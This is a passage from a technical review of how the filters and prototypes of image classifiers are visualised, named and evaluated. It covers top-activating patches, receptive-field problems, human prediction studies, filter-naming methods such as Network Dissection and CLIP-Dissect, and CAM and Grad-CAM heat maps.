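Radiologists rated each PIPNet3D prototype from the single scan that activated it most. For most other designs, people usually look at several images per filter. They examine the top-activating patches, the image regions where the filter responds most strongly, and work out what these have in common. Their conclusions depend partly on which images they see and how much of each.

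### The procedure

For one filter, the steps are:

1. Run every image in a dataset through the trained network.
2. For each image, record the highest value in the filter's feature map and its position.
3. Sort the images by this value and keep the top few, often nine or ten.
4. Convert each recorded position into a position in the image.
5. Crop the image around that point and show the crops side by side.

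The simplest way to do step 4 is to stretch the map to the size of the image. If the map has 7 by 7 positions and the image is 224 by 224 pixels, each position corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels. A peak in the second row and fifth column gives a patch covering pixel rows 33 to 64 and columns 129 to 160, which is about 2% of the image.

Small changes to these steps can produce a different set of patches. Some researchers rank images by the average of the feature map instead of its highest value. This can rank an image where the filter responds strongly to a small attribute, such as an orange beak, below one where it responds faintly across the whole background. The ranking should therefore use the same pooling as the model.

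Patches can also be selected by a threshold instead of a fixed number. Nauta and colleagues measured purity over every patch with a presence above 0.5. This method produces hundreds of patches for a common attribute and only a few for a rare one. The patches can come from training images, which show what the filter learned from, or from test images, which show whether it responds to the same thing in new pictures.

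ProtoPNet's display differs in the last two steps. It enlarges the map with bicubic interpolation, which fills in smooth values between the original positions, and draws the smallest box that contains the highest 5% of values. In a 224-by-224-pixel image, that 5% is about 2,500 pixels, which would fill a 50-by-50 square if packed together. If the map has two nearly equal peaks in opposite corners, the box covers almost the whole image. The interpolation also makes it look as if the model scored every pixel, although it scored only 49 positions.

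Another method, prototypical relevance propagation (PRP), traces a response backwards through the layers to the pixels that produced it. The two methods can disagree. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues, 2022) compared them on ProtoPNet's prototypes for the red-breasted merganser, a duck. The box marked the back of the head, while PRP highlighted the beak, so a person would probably name the prototype differently depending on the method used.

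### What lies outside the crop

A crop can also leave out pixels that affected the response. In *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024) calculated the average share of the image that can affect one position of the final map (the mean receptive field) for the backbones of earlier part-prototype models. It was 100% for most backbones, and the lowest was about 70%, for VGG-19. A box around 5% of the image may therefore make the response look more localized than it is.

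Carmichael and colleagues also object to stretching the map over the image, because this assumes that each position in the map matches the same place in the image. Swapping the rows and columns of a late layer, for example, would destroy the match, and the display would not correct for it. This objection matters less for ordinary convolutional networks, which mostly preserve the layout of the image. In addition, Luo and colleagues found that the pixels near the centre of a receptive field have the most influence. A crop is therefore often roughly right, but a response at the beak could still have depended on the wing as well.

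PixPNet changes both the display and the network. An algorithm first works out exactly which pixels can affect each position of the map. Each pixel in the heat map then gets the highest score of any position it can affect. If a pixel lies in two receptive fields with scores of 3 and 1, it gets 3.

This makes the display correct, but it would still cover the whole image if the receptive fields did. PixPNet therefore uses only the earlier layers of a backbone, where receptive fields are smaller. To choose where to cut, Carmichael and colleagues tested several networks at different depths on a small subset of ImageNet, looking for layers with both small fields and high accuracy. They then trained PixPNet on uncropped CUB photographs:

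| Backbone | Mean receptive field | Accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, up to the fourth pooling layer | 9.7% | 75.3% |
| VGG-16, up to the fifth pooling layer | 52.5% | 79.8% |
| VGG-19, up to the fifth pooling layer | 70.4% | 80.1% |
| ResNeXt, up to the third block | 100% | 81.8% |

Real localisation reduces accuracy here by about 6 percentage points. Even the smallest mean receptive field corresponds to a square about 70 pixels wide in a 224-pixel-wide image, large enough to hold a bird's head in many photographs. The most accurate version has a receptive field that covers the whole image, so its prototypes are no more tied to a part than ProtoPNet's.

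To compare the displays, Carmichael and colleagues started with an image of random pixels and restored the original pixels one at a time, beginning with those that each heat map ranked highest. With the VGG-13 version, the prototype's similarity score returned to its original level after 13% of the pixels were restored using the new display, and after 84% using the stretched map. Part of this advantage is guaranteed, because the score must return once every pixel in the receptive field is restored. The gap was smaller when the score was averaged over the whole process, at 97% of its original level with the new display and 88% with the stretched map. The stretched map therefore found most of the important pixels early but missed some.

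### Can people predict a filter's response?

If example images show what a filter detects, people who have seen them should be able to predict its response to a new image. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this with filters from InceptionV1. Participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated a filter and nine that activated it least. They then saw two more photographs, one from each extreme, and chose the one they expected to activate the filter strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

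In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 92% of the time. They also did the task with synthetic images, which a program makes by adjusting pixels until the filter responds as strongly as possible. They were right 82% of the time with these images and took almost four seconds longer per correct answer. Without any example images, they did little better than guessing.

The researchers had included natural photographs only as a baseline, and were surprised that they helped people more than synthetic images did. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an earlier article on visualising networks, had preferred synthetic images because things that merely occur together in photographs can mislead people. For example, the photographs that most strongly activate a feather filter will mostly show birds, so they also contain beaks, claws and sky, which a synthetic image should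 leave out.

A second experiment, with 23 participants, varied the number of examples. Accuracy was 73% with a single strongly activating photograph and 91% with nine from each extreme of activation. Participants' experience with neural networks made no significant difference. The radiologists saw only one scan for each PIPNet3D prototype, so they had a weak basis for judging it, although they could draw on medical knowledge.

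These results are probably close to the best people can do, because the photographs all came from the extremes of each filter's range. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the task on a much larger scale and then made it harder. They tested 767 units, mostly filters, from nine networks, and recruited more than 1,900 people online. About 76,000 of over 130,000 responses passed their checks for attention and reliability.

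With natural photographs, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network. Larger networks and larger training sets did not help, and the newer ConvNeXt and vision transformer scored slightly below InceptionV1, from 2014. This suggests that better backbones alone will not produce readable filters. All nine networks were ordinary ones, so the results do not show how well people would do with PIP-Net or Comprehensible CNN.

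For each unit, Zimmermann and colleagues drew the strongly activating examples from the top 180 of about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, and the photograph that people had to identify from the next 20. In a harder version, which covered two ResNet-50 networks, they took the photograph to identify from the 99th percentile of responses, or around rank 12,000. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic examples it was close to chance. Accuracy fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles, where they tested only natural examples. Units that were easy in the first version were not reliably easy in the harder ones.

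The responses tapered off smoothly, with no separate group of very strong ones. This suggests that the harder photographs showed the same kind of thing as the examples, and so that the test was fair. People who recognise the images a filter responds to most strongly may therefore still not know what it does in the other 99% of photographs.

The easy version may also overstate what people understand. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) points out that participants can solve some trials by elimination. In one trial, the weakly activating examples show that the unit does not detect corn, while the strongly activating ones have no obvious pattern. If one of the two choices shows corn, a person can pick the other without knowing what the unit detects. The paper describes a control experiment that replaces the strongly activating examples with uninformative images. Accuracy should fall to 50%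 if the task measures only understanding of the unit. Borowski and colleagues had already found that weakly activating examples tend to improve performance, and three of their participants called them important to their decisions.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a version of the task that makes elimination harder. Participants see two copies of the same photograph, each with a different part hidden behind a square, and decide which one activates the unit more. Its experiments tested synthetic examples, but the task would suit attribute filters well. Someone who believes a filter detects orange beaks should expect its response to fall when the square covers the beak and to stay about the same when the square covers the tail.

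All these experiments showed whole images as examples. Borowski et al. and Zimmermann et al. ranked theirs by the average of the feature map. The experiments therefore test whether examples help people, but not whether a small crop shows the right region.

Experiments with people are also expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, replaced the participants with a program that picks the photograph most similar to the strong examples. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, its agreement with people's choices reached 0.71 in early layers of ResNet-50 but was lower in later layers, where attribute filters are. Like people, the program became less accurate as the photographs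 became less extreme.

### What the strongest examples hide

Suppose a filter responds with 0.95 to orange beaks in 60 photographs and with 0.4 to orange leaves in 600 others. The ten patches with the strongest responses all show beaks, so a person would call it a beak filter. But its responses total 57 for beaks and 240 for leaves, so about 80% of its activity comes from leaves. If a class has a positive weight for this filter, leaves in the background will regularly raise that class's score.

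Early work on prototypes relied on the strongest patches. Chen and colleagues looked at the patches closest to three of ProtoPNet's prototypes and found only albatross heads for one, yellow wing stripes for another and gull feet for the third. They reported that a prototype's nearest patches generally share one meaning.

Sinhamahapatra and colleagues found less consistent examples. One prototype for the rusty blackbird shows the bird's neck, but in the closest test photographs it responded most strongly to the eyes, the beak or the neck. They also asked 15 people about prototypes for ten everyday ImageNet classes. The participants could guess the class from its ProtoPNet prototypes 98% of the time, but they rated only 27% of the prototypes totally useful for identifying it. People can therefore identify a class from a set of patches even when most individual patches explain little, especially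 with only ten very different classes to choose from.

### Patches that match for the wrong reason

Displaying matching patches also relies on the assumption that the network matches them for the same reason a person would. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption on ProtoPNet. They argue that ProtoPNet's explanations work only if the network rates two patches as similar exactly when a person does.

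For their main experiment, they chose 100 of the 200 species in CUB at random and saved the photographs of those species as heavily compressed JPEG files. JPEG compression discards fine detail and leaves faint traces that people barely notice. They then trained ProtoPNet with three different backbones and tested each one on photographs with the same pattern of compression and on the originals:

| Backbone | Same compression as in training | Original photographs |
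|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

The networks had learned to use the compression traces, which reveal whether a bird belongs to the compressed half of the species. For a compressed test photograph, the display could show a bird's head next to a similar head from a training photograph. For the original version of that photograph, that prototype's similarity score dropped sharply, although the two heads looked almost the same to a person. The order of the prototypes also changed, so the explanation would have shown different patches. A reader could not have learned from either display that compression mattered.

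This could happen with real data, for instance if one hospital supplies most of the images of a disease and stores them in its own format. Hoffmann and colleagues reduced the problem by compressing half of all training images at random, so compression no longer indicated the species. Accuracy was then between 74.6% and 77.7% on both kinds of test photograph. The similarity scores became more stable, but compression still affected them somewhat.

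In a second experiment, they added noise too faint for people to notice. It moved a prototype's best match from a bird's head to its belly, while the network still classified the bird correctly. With ResNet-18, they could move the match of at least one of the five strongest prototypes in 99.5% of 200 photographs. Training on noisy images reduced this to 34%, but accuracy on normal photographs fell from 75.8% to 56.3%. Such noise has to be designed for a particular network, so this result is less relevant to everyday use than the compression experiment.

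### PIP-Net across a whole test set

PIP-Net's training should make its prototypes more stable than ProtoPNet's, because it rewards the same response to two altered versions of a photograph. When Schlinge and colleagues slightly changed the brightness, contrast and colours of test images and added noise, blur and mild JPEG compression, PIP-Net's prototypes changed least in both position and strength. However, the compression was much weaker than Hoffmann and colleagues' and affected all classes alike, so the test does not show whether PIP-Net would avoid learning to use compression as a shortcut.

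They also checked whether the displayed region contained what the prototype responded to. They used PRP to draw a box around the most relevant 5% of pixels, added weak noise outside it and measured how much the response changed. The results were mixed for all three models but best for PIP-Net. ProtoPNet's prototypes depended more on parts of the image outside the box.

PIP-Net did less well across many images. A prototype often seemed to show one clear thing in a single photograph but several different things across the test set. In a dataset of 50 kinds of animal, the prototypes' meanings were very hard to guess, even for something as distinctive as a zebra's stripes. The prototypes also responded more to the background in this dataset and in another dataset of animals in varied surroundings.

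The models' low scores for part consistency fit this account but may exaggerate the problem. The published formula calculates the share of images in which the box contains each body part, then averages those shares across parts. If every box contains exactly one part and the average covers only parts that occur at least once, a prototype that marks the beak in 99 of 100 images and a wing in the other scores (0.99 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.5. A prototype that marks each in half of the images gets the same score. The low scores therefore show that prototypes respond to more than one part, but not how often. The coarser feature maps in this evaluation probably lowered the scores too.

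### Checks for a misleading display

Sampling patches across a filter's whole range of responses helps reveal a second attribute that it responds to. One way is to divide the range from zero to the maximum into five bands, show a few random patches from each, and state how many images fall into each band. Another is to draw images with probability proportional to the filter's response. For the filter that responds to orange beaks and leaves, about eight out of ten patches drawn this way would show leaves.

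Showing more patches also makes it less likely that a filter's second meaning goes unnoticed. If such a meaning accounts for 10% of the filter's activity, ten patches drawn this way will miss it 35% of the time, since 0.9 to the power of 10 is 0.35. With 30 patches, the risk falls to 4%.

The patches should come from images that were not used to train the classifier or to choose the filter's name. Otherwise, they may show a coincidence in the training photographs, such as a species always photographed on the same kind of branch. It also helps if one person describes the filter from one set of images and another uses that description to predict the filter's responses to a second set. The second set should include images that produce moderate responses, so that a description that works only for the strongest responses fails the test.

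Showing the full photograph next to each crop lets people see what the crop leaves out. They can test whether the surroundings matter by covering the patch, then covering everything else, and comparing the filter's responses. A filter for red legs should respond much less when the legs are covered and about the same when only the legs are visible. But covering most of a photograph creates an unusual image, and the filter may respond to the cover itself. Weak noise, as in Schlinge and colleagues' test, avoids this problem but leaves the surroundings partly visible, so a stable response does not prove that they are irrelevant.

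Programs can help decide which filters to inspect first. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes scores for how clearly a filter's example images share a theme and whether they contain several distinct meanings, and compares these scores with people's judgements. Such scores depend on which examples are used, so a program given only the top ten patches will also miss the leaves.

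These checks may not reveal a compression shortcut, because the patches look normal to a person. Finding one requires testing the filter on altered copies of the same images, for example with different compression, sharpness or colour balance. If a change that people barely notice greatly alters the filter's response, the filter detects something besides the visible attribute in its patches.

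## How a filter's attribute gets a name

Patches show where a filter responds, but a written explanation also needs words for what it responds to. Comprehensible CNN fixes these words before training and trains each filter to match its phrase. In Interpretable CNN, PIP-Net and QPM, someone has to name the filters after training. Such a name is a guess about which images make the filter respond, and a wrong guess makes the explanation wrong without changing the classifier's accuracy.

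Researchers developed the methods below mostly on ordinary networks. These methods rely on the filters' responses, so they could also be used to name the filters of an interpretable model.

### People who label patches

The simplest method is to show someone the image patches that activate a filter most strongly and ask for a phrase that describes them. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) tested phrases that people had written for the 256 filters in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. Raters looked at 15 images with the filter's strongest regions highlighted and decided whether the phrase described most of them. They accepted the phrases for 194 filters. A second group accepted 91% of those, so people largely agree on names for filters that have a clear one.

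Annotators can name a filter with any phrase, including one that no dataset has as a label. But naming all 2,048 filters of a ResNet-50 takes a lot of work, and annotators usually see only each filter's strongest responses.

### Overlap with outlined concepts

Bau and colleagues' own method, Network Dissection, replaces the annotator with a dataset called Broden. It combines several collections of images in which people have labelled objects, parts, materials, textures and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel, and a program has labelled the colours. For each filter k, the method finds the threshold that only 0.5% of its responses exceed, over all positions in all images. It enlarges each feature map to the size of the image and marks the pixels above the threshold as the mask M_k. It then compares this mask with the labelled area L_c of every concept c:

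IoU_kc = Σ |M_k ∩ L_c| / Σ |M_k ∪ L_c|

Intersection over union (IoU) is the shared area divided by the total area, as in the part interpretability scores for Interpretable CNN. Here, both areas are summed over the images. A filter is named after the concept with the highest IoU if that IoU exceeds 0.04.

This cut-off is low, and a filter can get a name that most of its responses don't fit. Suppose the images have 2 million pixels in total, so the mask covers the strongest 10,000. Of these, 1,200 lie on stripes, 3,000 on dogs and the other 5,800 on various things that overlap poorly with any label:

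| Concept | Labelled pixels | Shared with the mask | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 8,000 | 1,200 | 1,200 / 16,800 = 0.071 |
| Dog | 100,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 / 107,000 = 0.028 |

The method names this filter "stripes", although only 12% of its strong responses fall on stripes and more than twice as many fall on dogs. "Dog" fails because the filter misses most of the dog pixels. In general, a filter can be named after a rare concept even if only slightly more than 4% of its strong responses fall on that concept, provided they cover nearly all of the concept's pixels.

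The example assumes that every image has labels for both concepts. Bau and colleagues compute a concept's score only on images that have labels in that concept's category, such as textures. Responses to dogs in images without texture labels would therefore not count against "stripes".

Raters accepted Network Dissection's names for 71% of the 194 filters, compared with 91% for the human phrases. In one disagreement, people called a filter a window detector, while the method matched it to a chequered texture.

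Bau and colleagues also tested whether it makes sense to name single filters. They mixed the outputs of the 256 filters with a random rotation, which later layers can undo, so the network could still make the same predictions. The number of different concepts that matched at least one output fell by 80%. The original filters therefore match nameable concepts much better than arbitrary mixtures of them do, even without training for interpretability.

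### A distribution over phrases

Outlining concepts pixel by pixel is expensive. Guo and Farrell (2018), in *Semantic Network Interpretation*, use only captions of whole photographs, and give each filter a probability for every phrase instead of a single name. They extracted 9,649 adjective-noun phrases from captions of the birds in CUB. Bayes' rule gives the probability that phrase t describes filter f:

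p(t|f) ∝ p(t) · p(f|t)

The prior p(t) is the phrase's tf-idf score, which favours informative phrases such as "orange beak" over "small bird". *Neural Network Interpretation via Fine-Grained Textual Summarization* (Guo, Anderson and colleagues, 2019), another account of the method, computes p(f|t) by summing the filter's pooled responses to all photographs whose captions contain the phrase.

Take four photographs and equal priors:

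| Photograph | Response | Orange beak | White breast | Black head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | 0.8 | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | 0.1 | no | yes | no |
| 4 | 0.1 | no | yes | yes |
| Sum of responses | | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Probability | | 46% | 30% | 24% |

The calculation gives "white breast" full credit for the first photograph even if the filter responded only at the beak, because it ignores where the filter responded. Guo and Farrell argue that the many other photographs correct this, which is true as long as some orange-beaked birds have breasts of another colour.

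A sum also favours phrases that occur in many captions, and the tf-idf prior may not fully correct for this. "Black crown", the most frequent phrase in the captions, was among the top ten phrases for 179 filters, more than any other phrase.

Guo and Farrell's 2022 version includes a user study. Participants saw the highlighted regions of the images that activated a filter most strongly, along with the filter's five most probable phrases, and selected the phrases that fitted most of the regions. They judged 80.1% of the phrases accurate. This figure fell from 93.9% for the most probable phrase to 53.2% for the fifth, so the ranking is informative, but phrases at the end of the list are unreliable.

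A test without raters gave a weaker result. Guo, Anderson and colleagues used the probabilities to combine the feature maps into a heat map for a phrase, then compared the heat map's highest point with the marked body part. The distance between them was within a tenth of the bird's size in 12.2% of cases, compared with 8.5% when every filter had the same weight and 3.1% for random points. The probabilities evidently connect phrases with the right filters to some extent, but locate a part only roughly.

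### Names from models of images and language

LaViSE, which Yang, Kim and Joo (2022), in *Explaining Deep Convolutional Neural Networks via Latent Visual-Semantic Filter Attention*, introduced, learns to translate feature maps into words. It starts with labelled images and an existing table of word vectors, in which related words lie close together. For each labelled object, it keeps only the part of the feature maps that covers the object, and trains a small network to turn this into a vector v̂ near the vector v_t of the right word:

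loss = Σ_c max(0, 1 − v_t · v̂ + v_c · v̂)

The sum is over all the wrong words c. Because related words have similar vectors, the trained network can also produce words from a 400,000-word vocabulary that don't appear in the labels.

LaViSE names filter u by multiplying every feature map in the layer by its cosine similarity to the map of u and translating the result into words. Maps with peaks in the same places as u get the most weight. The method repeats this for the images that activate the filter most strongly and picks the words that come up most often. Raters accepted 70% of LaViSE's first-choice names for filters in a network trained on everyday scenes from the COCO dataset, compared with 42% of Network Dissection's.

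This procedure describes what the whole layer detects where u responds, which may be more than u detects. In the COCO experiment, Yang and colleagues also translated the complete feature maps of the strongest images without using the filter's map, and raters still accepted 66% of the names. On a second pair of datasets, with the same backbone type, raters accepted only 2% of the names produced without the filter's map, compared with 44% for the full method. So the filter's map can matter a lot, but a high acceptance rate alone doesn't prove that a name depends on it. As a further check, Yang and colleagues applied LaViSE to a network with random weights. LaViSE's top five words recovered only 0.9% of the matching labels, compared with 22.6% for a trained network.

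CLIP-Dissect needs no training and no labels. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, start with any collection of images and a list of possible names, such as the 20,000 most common English words. CLIP, the network that gives a picture and its caption similar embeddings, scores how well each word fits each image. The method then looks for the word whose scores best match the filter's responses. In the version that worked best, the score of word t for a filter is

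Σ_i log(1 + m_i · (p(t|x_i) − 1)) − λ log p(t)

Here p(t|x_i) is the probability that CLIP assigns to the word for image x_i. The number m_i is 0.998 for the image that activates the filter most, falls to 0.97 for the hundredth and is 0 for all others. A word that does not fit the top image at all loses only about 6.2 points (−log 0.002), so one odd image does not rule a name out. The last term, in which p(t) measures how well the word fits the other filters' images, favours words specific to this filter.

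Oikarinen and Weng tested the method on ResNet-50's output units, whose correct names are the class names. Choosing from the 1,000 ImageNet classes, it named 95% of the units correctly, compared with 16% for plain cosine similarity. Output units are easier to name than filters, because training ties each output unit to a single class. For hidden filters, crowd workers rated the names 3.57 out of 5 on average. They gave randomly chosen words 2.61, so some of that agreement would occur with any name.

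An image outside the top 100 adds log 1 = 0, so weaker responses don't affect the choice of name. The names usually fitted the top 0.1% of images well, but images drawn from the top 1% and 5% often showed things only slightly related to the name.

*LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger and colleagues, 2025) uses a multimodal language model to write the name. A separate method picks the filters that matter most for the prediction on a new photograph and finds example images with heat maps. GPT-4o then describes the pattern the examples share, explains how it appears in the new photograph and summarises the results. In a questionnaire, 21 volunteers agreed in 78% of their answers that the description fitted the example images, but in only 61% that it identified the highlighted area in the new photograph.

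One filter got the name "wooden cylindrical objects arranged in parallel or patterns" because its examples showed sticks and matches. In a photograph of a cheeseburger, it responded to the French fries, which is good evidence that "wooden" is wrong and that the filter detects long parallel shapes. But LLEXICORP kept the name and explained that fries share visual features with sticks and often accompany cheeseburgers, which shows how a fluent explanation can hide evidence that a name is wrong.

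A newer method, *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), uses the filter's responses to revise its name. A language model proposes a name, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the method measures how strongly the filter responds to them. The language model then uses the scores to propose a better name. This step repeats ten times, after which the model tries a broader name that covers the best ones. One search began with "pool table", found that "weightlifting" produced stronger responses, and ended with a suggestion such as "physical exercise".

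### Testing a name on all images

Raters who see only the images that activate a filter most strongly can judge whether a name fits those images, but not whether the filter also responds to other images that fit the name. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) separates the two questions. It defines recall as the share of filter-activating images that fit the name, and precision as the share of images fitting the name that activate the filter.

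Imagine a filter that responds to the coats of a zebra, a tiger and a tabby, but not to a black cat, a brown horse or a striped shirt:

| Name | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Cat fur | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Animal fur | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Stripes | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Striped coat | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If a filter detects striped coats, the broader name "animal fur" can score as well as "striped coat" on recall, and the narrower name "zebra" can score as well on precision. User studies like Guo and Farrell's measure something close to recall, so the names in that study could be too broad despite its 80.1% result.

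Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two sanity checks for measures of name quality. One randomly removes half of a correct name's labels to imitate a name that is too narrow. The other adds as many false labels as true ones to imitate a name that is too broad. A useful measure should give a lower score both times. Of the 18 measures they tested, only five clearly passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score and the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall never dropped when they added labels. Many of the others failed because most concepts are rare, so images that neither fit the name nor activate the filter dominate the score.

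IoU passes the test, so Network Dissection's weakness in the stripes example comes from its low cut-off rather than its formula. The IoU of 0.071 correctly indicates a poor match, but it is still above the cut-off.

Correlation was best at separating right from wrong names for units with a known function. But computing it requires someone to decide for every image whether the name applies. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that this would cost about $600 per name. They cut the cost by a factor of about 150, partly by showing raters the images that affect the correlation most and correcting for the uneven selection.

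Rater errors are another obstacle, especially for rare attributes. Crowd workers were wrong about 13% of the time. At that rate, if 100 of 10,000 photographs show a striped coat, a single rater would correctly mark about 87 of them and wrongly mark nearly 1,300 others. The crowd study therefore combines several answers with Bayes' rule. With a starting probability of 1%, two yes votes out of three raise the probability that the attribute is present to only 6%, while three yes votes raise it to 75%.

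In this study, a method called Linear Explanations produced the best names overall. It describes a filter as a weighted sum, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. It beat recent methods based on language models, which suggests that a single fluent phrase is often the wrong format.

Tests with generated images are easier to run but favour narrow names, because pictures of zebras can show that a filter responds to zebras but not whether it also responds to tigers. For ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a generated picture of the concept named by LINE activated the filter more than a control image 97% of the time, compared with 88% for the best earlier method. But LINE also uses generated pictures to choose its names, so this test may favour it. When Zaigrajew and colleagues compared the filter's responses with how well each image fitted the name, as scored by a model similar to CLIP, the correlation was only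 0.08 for LINE and no higher than 0.07 for the earlier methods. The model's scores are imperfect, but such low correlations give little reason to think that the names predict responses across ordinary images.

### Why names go wrong

Sometimes the vocabulary lacks the right word. Network Dissection can only assign concepts from Broden, so a filter it leaves unnamed may still detect something obvious to a person. With a list of single words, CLIP-Dissect could not name a filter "striped coat" and would have to use "stripes", "fur" or "zebra" instead. On average, about a quarter of the names from LINE's open-ended search were missing from the predefined vocabularies.

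When two attributes occur together, a filter that detects one can be named after the other, even when the right word is available. CLIP-Dissect named one early filter "zebra" although it probably detects stripes, and another "underwater" although it probably detects blue. Human annotators also named the second filter "underwater". Only images that contain one attribute without the other, such as a photo of a blue car, can show which name is right, as with Comprehensible CNN's counter-images.

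A filter with several meanings often gets a name that covers only one of them. Several methods address this by joining names with "or", naming strong and weak responses separately, or using weights, as Linear Explanations does. Guo, Anderson and colleagues point out that other filters can sometimes show which meaning applies. If one filter responds to blue heads and black heads and a second only to blue heads, a response from the first alone suggests a black head. This can make an explanation of the whole decision more accurate, but the first filter still has no single correct name.

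### "Striped coat" or "cat fur"?

A filter whose strongest patches show tigers and tabbies could deserve either name. A large test set may not decide between them. If it contains 90 striped cats, 10 black cats and 10 zebras, a perfect striped-coat filter has an IoU of 1 with its own name and still 0.82 with "cat fur". For a real filter with some errors, the difference could easily disappear. The test needs enough images for which the names predict different responses:

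| Image | "Striped coat" | "Cat fur" | "Stripes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby or tiger | high | high | high |
| Black cat | low | high | low |
| Zebra | high | low | high |
| Striped shirt | low | low | high |

The images should be new, and whoever chooses the name should write down the predictions before seeing the responses. Each group should vary in pose and background, since tigers in tall grass could otherwise make a grass filter look like a stripe filter. The filter should respond weakly to black cats and shirts compared with ordinary tabbies, not just compared with the ten best examples.

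Editing the images gives more direct evidence. Zaigrajew and colleagues use an image generator to remove the named concept from a photograph and measure how far the filter's response falls. If a filter detects stripes, removing a tabby's stripes while keeping its fur should lower the response sharply, and adding stripes to a black cat should raise it. An edit of similar size elsewhere in the picture serves as a control, because the filter may react to traces of the editing.

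A filter that passes these tests on cats but doesn't respond to zebras should be called "striped cat fur". If it also responds to zebras and striped shirts, it should be called "stripes", and a striped sofa will raise the score of any class that gives the filter a positive weight.

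## Comparison with explanations computed after training

The methods for naming filters also work on ordinary networks, so one could train the most accurate classifier available and explain it afterwards. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against this for decisions that can seriously harm people, such as those in medicine and criminal justice.

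### Rudin's argument and the replies

Rudin mostly discusses explanations that are themselves models, built to imitate a black box (a model that is too complicated for people to follow or that its owner keeps secret). She argues that such an imitation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the black box everywhere could replace it. If the two agree in 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10%, and users can't trust it in any particular case.

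A model built to imitate another could match all of its predictions and still explain them incorrectly. Suppose a model uses age and criminal record to predict whether a person will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in the data Rudin has seen, so an imitation that uses race could make nearly the same predictions. It would then wrongly suggest that the original model relies on race, which was not one of its inputs.

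Heat maps show which parts of an image a network used, but not how it used them. Rudin shows a photograph whose heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. She adds that researchers often publish only the map for the correct class, so readers can't notice the similarity.

She recommends using models that people can read directly instead. She calls the belief that such models are less accurate a myth, mainly for data whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or number of arrests. For images, she claims only that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. The results in earlier sections roughly agree with this, although the loss in accuracy ranged from less than one percentage point to about six.

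Post-hoc methods need no retraining and leave accuracy unchanged, and some work with any model, according to a review by Wickramanayake and colleagues. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* adds that intrinsically explainable algorithms cannot adequately model many real problems. It cites the view that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best results on average, even if nobody can understand how it reaches them.

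Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong applies to those that imitate a whole model. Other methods, including some heat maps, give an exact fact about one step of a model without reproducing the rest.

### Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM

Class activation mapping (CAM) requires a network that ends with average pooling and a linear layer. Let m_d(i, j) be the response of filter d at position (i, j), and let Z be the number of positions. Leaving out the constant for each class, the score of class k is

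s_k = Σ_d w_dk · (1/Z) Σ_ij m_d(i, j)

Changing the order of the sums gives

s_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij Σ_d w_dk · m_d(i, j)

The inner sum is CAM's value at position (i, j), so the average of the heat map is exactly the class score. Take three filters and a map with only four positions. Each cell below is a class weight times a response, divided by four:

| Filter | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Total |
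|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped coat | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Hooves | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Water | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

The row totals are the filters' contributions, and the column totals form the heat map. Each set adds up to 1.3. At position 2, the heat map shows only the total of 0.5, not that 0.2 came from stripes and 0.3 from hooves. Two classes that use different filters at the same positions can therefore have nearly identical maps, as in Rudin's example.

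Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, extended the idea to networks with more complicated layers after the last feature maps, such as VGG-16. These networks have no single class weight for each filter. Grad-CAM uses the gradient instead, which measures how much the class score would change if a response rose slightly, and averages it over all positions:

α_dk = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂s_k / ∂m_d(i, j)

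map_k(i, j) = max(0, Σ_d α_dk · m_d(i, j))

The second formula sets negative values to zero to keep only the regions that support the class. In a network with average pooling and a linear layer, α_dk is the class weight times a constant, so Grad-CAM gives the CAM map with its negative values set to zero. Even then, the map no longer adds up to the class score; in the example, its total would be 1.5 instead of 1.3.

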